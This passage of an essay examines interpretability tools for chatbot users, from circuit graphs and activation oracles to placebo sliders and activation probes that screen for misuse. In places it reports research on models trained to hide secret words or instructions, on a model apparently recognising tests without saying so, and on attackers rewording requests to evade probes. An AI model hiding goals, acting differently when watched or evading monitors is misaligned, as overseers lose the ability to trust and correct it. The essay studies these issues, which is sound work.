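The smaller model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths to the answer. One leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other leads from Jordan's name to features that make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path much less, as one would expect if the two paths work in parallel.

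These follow-up experiments are necessary because the graph describes the substitute network, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the model itself. The graph for Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. This fits the graph, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 plus 6.

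### How much expertise the graphs demand

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Automatic pruning often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then label the features and group related ones by hand, which Anthropic says takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form the groups automatically, but Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that no automatic method could make all the groupings they needed.

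Experts also make mistakes. In the arithmetic study, Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by checking the feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. No such complete check exists for a feature related to refusal or deception.

Readers of a graph also need to know what it leaves out. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. A researcher would recognise the gap, but a newcomer might conclude that the model had just copied a letter. In another case, the model refused a request for malware in which some words had scrambled letters. Most of the nodes for those words were "error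 nodes", which stand for whatever the substitute network failed to reproduce, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs and a public website, run by Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Anyone can therefore open a graph, but the software doesn't make the graphs easier to interpret.

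Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make interpretability analyses easier for non-experts to understand by adding AI-written explanations. Their web application, ELIA, analyses the open model OLMo 2 and shows circuit graphs, a map of task types and heatmaps of influential words. A Qwen model that can read images receives each chart with a summary of its data and describes the chart in ordinary language.

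In a study of ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, novices and students with language model experience both averaged at least 95% on the comprehension questions. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant relationship between experience and score (a correlation of 0.30, p = .23) and suggest that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners. With only 18 people, however, this correlation is inconclusive, like the PatchLens result. The questions may also have been easy, since scores near the maximum leave little room for experience to help. Nobody answered them without ELIA or with the AI explanations removed. In interviews, students said that the main circuit graph overwhelmed them, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

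ELIA also checks its own explanations. The Qwen model splits each explanation into separate claims. A program then compares the claims with the data, and Qwen helps check the vaguer ones. Between 87% and 100% of claims passed, depending on the type of chart. But a claim can pass without being fully tested. One explanation included the claim that the word "of" was important in connecting "capital" to "France". This passed because the influence score for "of" was above a threshold, but that score doesn't measure whether "of" connected the other two words.

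### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers can also insert an activation into a separate prompt and have the model describe it, an approach called Patchscopes. The description may be unreliable because the model has never had to interpret middle-layer activations as part of its input. *LatentQA* therefore trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. The decoder that Choi and colleagues used to read a chatbot's inferences about its users is a specialised decoder of this kind.

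Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody knows everything that an activation represents. LatentQA avoids this problem by putting known information into the activations. As Barez and colleagues describe, another language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and questions and answers about it. The researchers record the target model's activations while it processes the instruction, then train the decoder to answer the questions correctly from those activations.

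Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*. Besides questions about planted instructions, their decoders learned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, and to reconstruct the words just before or after an activation. The decoder, or oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, an activation from the model under study is scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation and added to it at an early layer. DimSteer's sliders use the same kind of addition, but here it gives the oracle the information it needs to answer in words.

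Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it, and the word doesn't appear in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It also identified hidden instructions in another model 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These results show that oracles can recover information missing from the visible text. But the oracle was usually wrong about the secret word, and a user who didn't already know the word would have no way to tell which answers to believe.

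### Translating activations without a question

Natural language autoencoders produce a description without a question to prompt it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model together. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, which requires no labels from people. The researchers measure success as

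share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.3, the share explained is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs, the text sometimes became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and by penalising text that strayed too far from normal language. They tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

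A description might explain a puzzling answer. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

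They also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behavior. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the rhyme with the new words about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. Editing a sentence is a more natural control than a slider, but a control that works about half the time is not reliable enough for a product.

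### How a fluent explanation can be wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain invented details, and that these errors did not become rarer with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore advise readers to look for broad themes and repeated claims.

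This advice comes from claims about the text, which researchers could check against the text. Users can do the same, but they can't check the claims they would care about most, those about the model's thinking, such as whether it suspects the user of lying. Themes may be more reliable for those claims too, but the experiments don't establish this.

Researchers can test such claims indirectly by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They found them in only 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 safety and ability tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its visible text. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results are good evidence that the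 descriptions track something real, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% would not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

Questions add another source of error because they suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their system into an oracle and asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident but fabricated story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question changed the oracles' test scores by about ten percentage points. A user who asks "Were you trying to flatter me?" could therefore get a fluent "yes" that reflects the question more than the activation.

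A correct answer can be misleading too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone, in which case the user could have learned as much by rereading the chat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on most of their basic tests. A stricter approach is to look for facts that the model can't or won't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tasks such as naming the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. For comparison, it also asks the model the same question directly, in 32 wordings.

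An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which an oracle doesn't report a concept even though the activation contains it. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activation may still contain one that the oracle can't put into words.

Even a true description may not explain the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The training rewards text that lets the second copy rebuild an activation, much as a good description of a suspect lets police find the right person without revealing a motive. A further experiment, such as the edited rhyme, is needed to show that the described content affected the answer.

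### Tests with ordinary users

No published study appears to have tested any of these decoders with lay users. Karvonen and colleagues scored their oracles on tasks with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on AI graders, their own reading and an AI agent that used the descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. When the agent had no access to the model's training data, it found the cause of the misalignment more often with the descriptions than without them. However, the agent was a capable Claude model that could query the suspect model repeatedly and read large amounts of text.

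People can already try natural language autoencoders for several open models on a public page from Anthropic and Neuronpedia. Each activation produces up to about 500 tokens of description, so a reply of 100 tokens could come with 50,000 tokens of explanation. The descriptions also become less well written as training improves the reconstruction. A product would have to select or summarise them, probably with another language model, which could add errors.

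## Feeling informed and in control compared with being so

The most favourable results for activation displays and sliders come from questionnaires. People enjoyed TalkTuner's dashboard, rated the MIT chart helpful and found that DimSteer's sliders took less effort than typing. These answers measure perceived transparency and perceived control, which are how well users say they understand a model and can direct it. Experiments with other software show that people can feel informed or in control when they are not.

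### How researchers measure each

Researchers measure whether people feel informed and in control by asking them to rate statements such as "I felt in control", interviewing them, or asking whether they would use the system again. Many researchers write new questions for each study and never check what the answers measure. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale more carefully in *Perceived System Predictability*. They cut 60 candidate statements down to six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and tested these on 200 people. The average of a person's six ratings measures how predictable the system feels to them.

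Measuring actual understanding requires a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting what the system will do in a case people haven't seen or finding errors planted by researchers. To measure actual control, researchers can set a target, such as an e-mail that independent readers would rate 6 out of 10 for formality, and see how close people get. Bo and colleagues did something similar when they compared people's stated preferences with the chatbot's replies.

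Feelings and behaviour can also differ when it comes to trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked an AI's answers about research papers to evidence. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface (p = .015), but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

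People's ratings of how well they understand a chatbot can differ from how well they predict its behavior. For example, suppose 300 people chat with a chatbot for ten minutes. A third see no gauge, a third see a working sycophancy gauge, and a third see one that moves at random. Everyone then rates their understanding and predicts, for 20 new conversations, whether the chatbot will give in to a user who insists on something false.

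| Invented group | "I understand how this chatbot behaves" (1 to 7) | Correct predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No gauge | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Random gauge | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Working gauge | 5.7 | 12.2 |

A study with only the first and last groups would report that the gauge raised perceived transparency by 1.5 points. Judging by the random gauge, 1.3 of those points come from having any gauge at all and 0.2 from the information in the readings. The predictions hardly change with either gauge.

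Schuff and colleagues found a similar split in a real experiment, in which 200 people used a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how well people predicted its output. Making the program more random led to worse predictions, yet it felt no less predictable. This is a concern for chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. People who found the program more predictable still tended to predict it better, but those who trusted it more tended to predict it less well.

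### Sliders that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a "popularity" slider for a Twitter feed. The slider put the posts in random order, but it raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider. If activation sliders had an effect of this size, it could explain much of the enthusiasm for them.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a fake slider that shuffled the posts, some had a button that only swapped the top two items, and some had no controls. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

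One reason the effect was small is that few people used the sliders. Of the 226 people with the fake slider, 64 used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The working slider had no clear advantage, so ratings of control could not show whether a slider worked.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the fake slider in the 2018 study may have been useful, because the feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider let users see more. A fake version of DimSteer's sliders could be useful in the same way, since each move would still produce a new draft.

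People can also mean different things by "control." In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people with a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues think people who never used the slider may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. In the main experiment, answers to the two questions about control correlated at only 0.36, so the questions may not have measured the same thing. A higher rating for a chatbot slider might likewise mean only that people like having the option.

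In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*) found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a result they wanted unless it really improved their chances. Together with Hsu and colleagues' result, this suggests that a fake slider would produce only part of a large rise in ratings. But most of the differences reported for activation sliders are modest or come from small groups, so even a weak placebo effect could matter.

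### Explanations without content

In the best-known experiment on empty explanations, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Real and empty explanations led to similar levels of trust, generally higher than with no explanations.

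The explanations may also have changed what people did. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, a split of zero to four would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test that also measured learning. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw useful explanations, one saw empty ones, and one saw none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those who had seen useful ones made smaller errors in the test (p = .0025). The empty explanations didn't significantly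 improve performance over having none. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown a designer which explanations helped people learn.

Empty explanations do not always make people more satisfied or more likely to follow an AI. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used chess puzzles, people were not significantly more satisfied with empty explanations than with none. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. This may be because people have their own opinions about songs and a poor argument gives them something to reject. Few users have their own view of how sycophantic a chatbot's activations are, so they may be less likely to reject a poor explanation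 of them.

### Reading too much into highlights

Some displays, such as ELIA's heatmaps, highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with highlights of this kind. When the highlights made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see how often it was right. They seem to have assumed that a good classifier relies on the same parts of an image as a person would.

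The same assumption could mislead people who use displays of named features. A model may get a question right using features that look irrelevant to a person, and an accurate display would then make it seem less reliable than it is. A designer could also make a poor model seem better by showing only the features that look sensible. In *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, a survey of 60 papers, Belosevic (2025) points out that such displays assume the model's attention matches human reasoning and give users no way to question this.

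### What explanations from language models do to judgement

Experiments with language models have measured both how people feel about an explanation and whether it helps them spot a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented AI called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether an explanation followed it, and whether the response included links to sources.

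When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was so high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. People also rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, so judging the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

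Sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, though people clicked on them only about 28% of the time. A source lets users check the answer against something outside the model. Users can check a gauge of their age in a similar way, because they know how old they are, but they have nothing similar to check a sycophancy gauge against.

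Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested models' written reasoning. They gave five groups of 25 school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

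| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the full reasoning. The figures for full reasoning therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing arguments for and against an answer looks like the best option, with acceptance of wrong answers falling from 54.2% to 46.9%. But each of these figures comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop is about one standard error and could easily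 be chance.

The last column matters more for displays of a model's internals. People most often felt they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read the argument for that answer. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it contained no information about how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. DeepSeek R1's own reasoning, which at least came from the same run as the answer, got the lowest rating. An interface that people rate highly for transparency may therefore give them the least information about the model.

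People judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful (55.8% correct) than when they did not (66.7%). They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful. People rated helpfulness after making their judgements, so they may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture and story, with the AI's moral verdict and its reasons. People noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of cases where the reasoning left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Their trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict. Confident wording made them less likely to notice errors but didn't change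 how much they said they trusted the system.

A dashboard has room for only a few readings, so its most likely errors are omissions. Park and colleagues' result suggests that users would often not notice when an important reading was missing.

### A gauge that moved at random

None of the studies of TalkTuner, the MIT displays, Steerable Chatbots and DimSteer compared the system with a sham version. The closest experiment on a display, *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), did not involve activations. Twelve people wrote about emotional events from the past three days while a "mood meter" appeared to assess how positive their writing was. The needle actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift up or down.

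The median rating of the meter was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people tested it as they wrote and still believed in it. One typed "father", saw the needle rise and concluded that the algorithm associated family with being nice. Another excused a bad reading by saying "I did not give it enough to work with". With 12 people and no working meter for comparison, the study can't show how common this is, but it does show that a user's own experiments are weak evidence that a meter works. A live display of a chatbot's traits makes the same mistake easy, since it changes after every message and the user can always find something in the message to explain the change.

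People may defer to a machine even about themselves. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier system, KnowMe, which inferred people's personalities from their social media posts and let them correct the result. Even people who disagreed with the result hesitated to correct it. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people found made-up AI predictions about their own behaviour highly believable, especially if they believed in astrological predictions. TalkTuner's pins help only users willing to overrule its inferences. Users can easily reject a wrong age or gender, but they might accept a wrong inference about their mood or personality.

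### Other reasons for good ratings

A new control is interesting to play with, and a single session can't show whether the interest lasts. Participants used the MIT displays for about ten minutes. *Steering While It Speaks* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) tested voice controls for a spoken morning briefing over four weeks. The controls did not steer activations, and the only participant was Ouilhet Olmos, who had built the system. Ouilhet Olmos used the controls in five of seven briefings in the first week and in none of five in the third, though they were still available. They had worked every time, so a fault does not explain the drop. One builder's habits prove little about other people, but someone who made the controls had more reason than most to keep using them.

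Participants may also want to please the researchers. In the DimSteer study, they could easily guess that Mallavarapu and Gu had built the sliders and not the ordinary chat window. Saying "I would use this again" is polite and commits them to nothing. Researchers could instead let people choose an interface for a later task, or count how often they open the panel without being asked.

The description of a tool can also raise expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did clicking tasks with what they believed were different kinds of computer mouse. The hardware and its settings never changed, but technical-sounding descriptions led people to expect to do better, without improving their performance. Telling users that a panel "reads the AI's internal state" could likewise raise their ratings of it, even if the readings were wrong.

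Eiband and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, and the same approach would work for activations. A sham gauge could replay the readings from another person's conversation, so its movements would look realistic but be unrelated to the chat on the screen. A sham slider could steer along a random direction, which changes the text without adding the quality on the label. If people rated the real and sham versions equally, their ratings would not reflect the readings or the steering. The real version might still help people predict the chatbot's behavior or reach a target, as the useful explanations did in Shymanski and colleagues' study, so researchers need to measure both ratings and performance.

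### Is the feeling worth something by itself?

A defender of these interfaces could reply that feeling informed and in control is worth having whether or not people perform better. The simplest reason is that the feeling is comforting. Hsu and colleagues mention lift buttons that don't close the doors and crossing buttons that don't change the lights, which give people a sense of control with little downside. They also cite a survey in which 76% of people said they would accept a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help. By the same reasoning, a slider that makes someone happier with a birthday message may be worth having even if it does very little. This reasoning holds when little is at stake and the user wouldn't mind learning the truth, so it doesn't extend to a chatbot that gives medical advice.

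Feelings also affect whether people keep using something that works. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. Similarly, a gauge that improved people's predictions might feel confusing, and people might turn it off. This is a good reason to measure perceived transparency as well as actual understanding.

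The reply is weaker when the supposed benefit is that informed users will question the system more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when a right answer came with an explanation. Some of that drop is reasonable, since the explanation may have answered their question. But the share fell almost as far for wrong answers, from 65.3% to 27.6%, so feeling informed made people less inclined to ask even when they most needed to.

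Explanations can have the opposite effect if they reveal a problem. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on its wrong answers. Some TalkTuner users also lost trust in the chatbot after seeing stereotyped answers. A display can therefore encourage questions if it shows people things that look wrong, but one that mostly reassures people will probably discourage them from asking. Counting the questions people ask and the errors they catch would show which effect a display has.

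Consent depends most on whether the control works. Telling users that a chatbot profiles them, and letting them refuse, respects their wishes even if they never look at the gauges. But if someone agrees to a conversation because they have switched the profiling off, and the switch does nothing, they have agreed on false terms. Facebook once let users limit their data to "Friends Only" while still passing it to apps those friends used, and a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Hsu and colleagues also cite research in which people shared more information when they had finer control over who could see it. A privacy control that didn't work could therefore lead people to tell a chatbot more about themselves than they would with no control.

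## What stands between the prototypes and everyday products

Anyone with a web browser can try activation steering for free, but not on the chatbot they normally use. As of early December 2026, no major chat product appears to let users read or steer its model's activations. Several AI companies read activations while their models run, but they use the readings to catch misuse.

### What people can use now

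Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public circuit graphs, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and directions, see which texts activate them, and use them to steer a model. The site includes open-weight models such as Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but not Claude, Gemini or GPT-6. Steering a model on the site doesn't change the chatbot on a visitor's phone. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site's founder, Lin (2025), promises tools "for absolutely everyone", but describes the site's purpose as speeding up interpretability research.

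Goodfire came closer to selling steering as a product. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop interface for changing the features of Llama-3-8B. In December 2024 the company launched Ember, a service that let developers do the same with larger Llama models from their own programs. Goodfire named the Japanese company Rakuten and the safety group Apollo Research among its early users. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying that the interface and the developer service were deprecated. API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire* reports that the company is moving this work into Silico, a platform that also covers the life sciences.

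Transluce, the laboratory that developed the decoder that reads a chatbot's assumptions about its users, also built an interface called Monitor. Transluce describes it, in text copied on Ecosyste.ms, as a way for people to observe, understand and steer a model's internal computations. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk from December 2024, Steinhardt explained that small open models write the neuron descriptions that Monitor displays. The talk's examples were investigations of puzzling model behaviour, which is work for researchers rather than something most people would do when using a chatbot for everyday tasks.

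### The settings in ordinary chatbots

ChatGPT's settings look a little like DimSteer's sliders. Since December 2025, users have been able to choose more, less or the default amount of warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The same menu covers emoji, headers and lists. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says the chatbot "will try to follow that style" but does not explain how the settings work.

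They probably work through written instructions. ChatGPT also has a menu of personalities, such as Professional and Quirky, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* gives outside developers prompts for such personalities. Its description of Professional is identical to the one in ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI's *Customizing Your ChatGPT Personality* adds that a saved memory can override a personality, as one would expect if both were text in the same prompt. The override is not conclusive evidence, because typed requests can also override activation steering, as some did in the Steerable Chatbots study.

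Newer settings don't involve activations either. *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* (Jalloh, 2026) lists a slider for ChatGPT's "thinking effort", a menu of modes in Gemini and a monthly recap in Claude, all from November 2026. The companies may see no reason to use steering for tone. Prompting did better than steering in AxBench, and a setting made of text is easier to write, check and move to the next model.

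### Companies read activations to catch misuse

The best evidence that activation readings can work in a large product comes from safety filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic estimates that the whole system increases computation by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, which did not use probes. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

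Google uses probes in the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same requests. Combining the two worked best. A request with a very low probe score passes, one with a very high score counts as an attack, and a language model judges the rest. The language model read only about 8% of the requests.

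In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), Reflection AI attached a probe to Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that is much larger than those in the user studies. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates its score at every token. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%.

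At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the Reflection AI probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor in which the language model Kimi K3 read the text. The probe was trained and tested on labels from a language model that read the text slowly, in many steps. The result therefore shows that a small trained probe can usefully reproduce careful reading quickly and with little compute, but it does not show that activations reveal something the text does not.

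Reading traits from a model's activations adds little computation. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. Reading six traits from one activation takes another 6 × 4,096 = 24,576, or about one for every 325,000 that the model already performs. Steering adds a similarly small amount. Decoders that describe activations in words need far more computation, since one description can be longer than the model's reply.

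All these safety probes serve the provider. A probe that looks for harmful intent infers something about the user, much as TalkTuner's gauges do, but the user doesn't see the score. Providers have a good reason to hide it, since an attacker could reword a request until the score fell. Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison with speedometers doesn't do much to address that risk. But a security engineer whom the probe mistakes for an attacker can't see the score to correct it. A notice after the refusal, with a way to appeal, would help the engineer without giving attackers a live score to test their wording against.

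### Why a gauge for users is harder to build

Providers of closed models give outsiders text but not activations, so only Anthropic can build an activation gauge for Claude, and only OpenAI can build one for GPT-6. Outsiders also could not check whether such a gauge was accurate, or even connected to the model. Comparing its readings with the chatbot's replies would not settle the question. When a chatbot replied kindly but had a negative empathy score, for example, the replies alone could not show whether the score was wrong.

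The provider would then have to keep the gauge working as its models changed. Jalloh reports that ChatGPT's menu now offers "Latest" in place of a model's name, and that Gemini's modes use different underlying models, so a person could change models without noticing. Each model needs its own directions, and the scales have to match across models. Otherwise, an empathy score might jump from 40% to 70% because the system had switched models mid-conversation. Sliders need matching scales too, because someone who has found a comfortable setting for formality would expect it to have the same effect next month.

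Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that most research software for reading activations can't run inside the programs companies use to serve models to many people. Those programs save money by processing several users' requests together, so the probing software has to track which activations belong to which user. A mistake in a user-facing gauge could show one person's inferred age and income to another. Khatri's free software does this tracking. It can run a probe alongside the model without delaying the reply, which would suit a gauge, or pause the model until the probe finishes, which a safety filter needs to stop a reply before the next token.

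Chatbots usually store the results of processing earlier messages to avoid repeating the work for every reply. If a slider steers the model while it reads those messages, moving the slider makes the stored results out of date. The system must then either process the whole conversation again or mix results from the old and new settings.

Even a well-engineered gauge may become less accurate in a long conversation. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. Averaging is one problem. If 20 tokens of a 10,000-token document each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.002, so a harmful passage barely changes it. One of the new probes therefore uses the highest score instead. That works for an alarm, but one flattering sentence would keep a sycophancy gauge built this way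 high for the rest of the conversation. In the published user studies of trait gauges, each conversation lasted about ten minutes, too short to show which method people would find useful.

The safety probes also have two advantages that a gauge for users would lack. First, their designers can write a policy that defines a harmful request, then use it to label many examples. Reflection AI used more than a million labelled passages. Nobody has an equally definite standard for how empathetic a chatbot is. Second, when a safety probe raises a false alarm, a more capable classifier can often correct it before the user notices, whereas the user would see a gauge's mistake on the screen. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so a gauge that misled one in a thousand of them each week would mislead 1.2 million people.

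The misuse probes show that activations can be read even in large models. It is much less clear whether the gauges and sliders from the user studies would work on large models, because participants in those studies used models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Being able to read something from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee being able to control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that flag likely factual errors before a model answers, then tried to correct those errors by steering, which failed in all seven models. In all but the smallest models, confidence measured from the output probabilities predicted errors at least as well as the probe did, so a product might not need activations for a gauge of likely errors.

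Sliders also need to be tested at different strengths and in combination. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each produced one task but produced an unrelated one when added together. These vectors were built to behave strangely, so they don't show how often an ordinary slider would, but they do show that a company can't safely test a few settings and assume that the others will produce something in between. A panel of eight sliders with five positions each has 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations.

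### Who chooses what users can see and change

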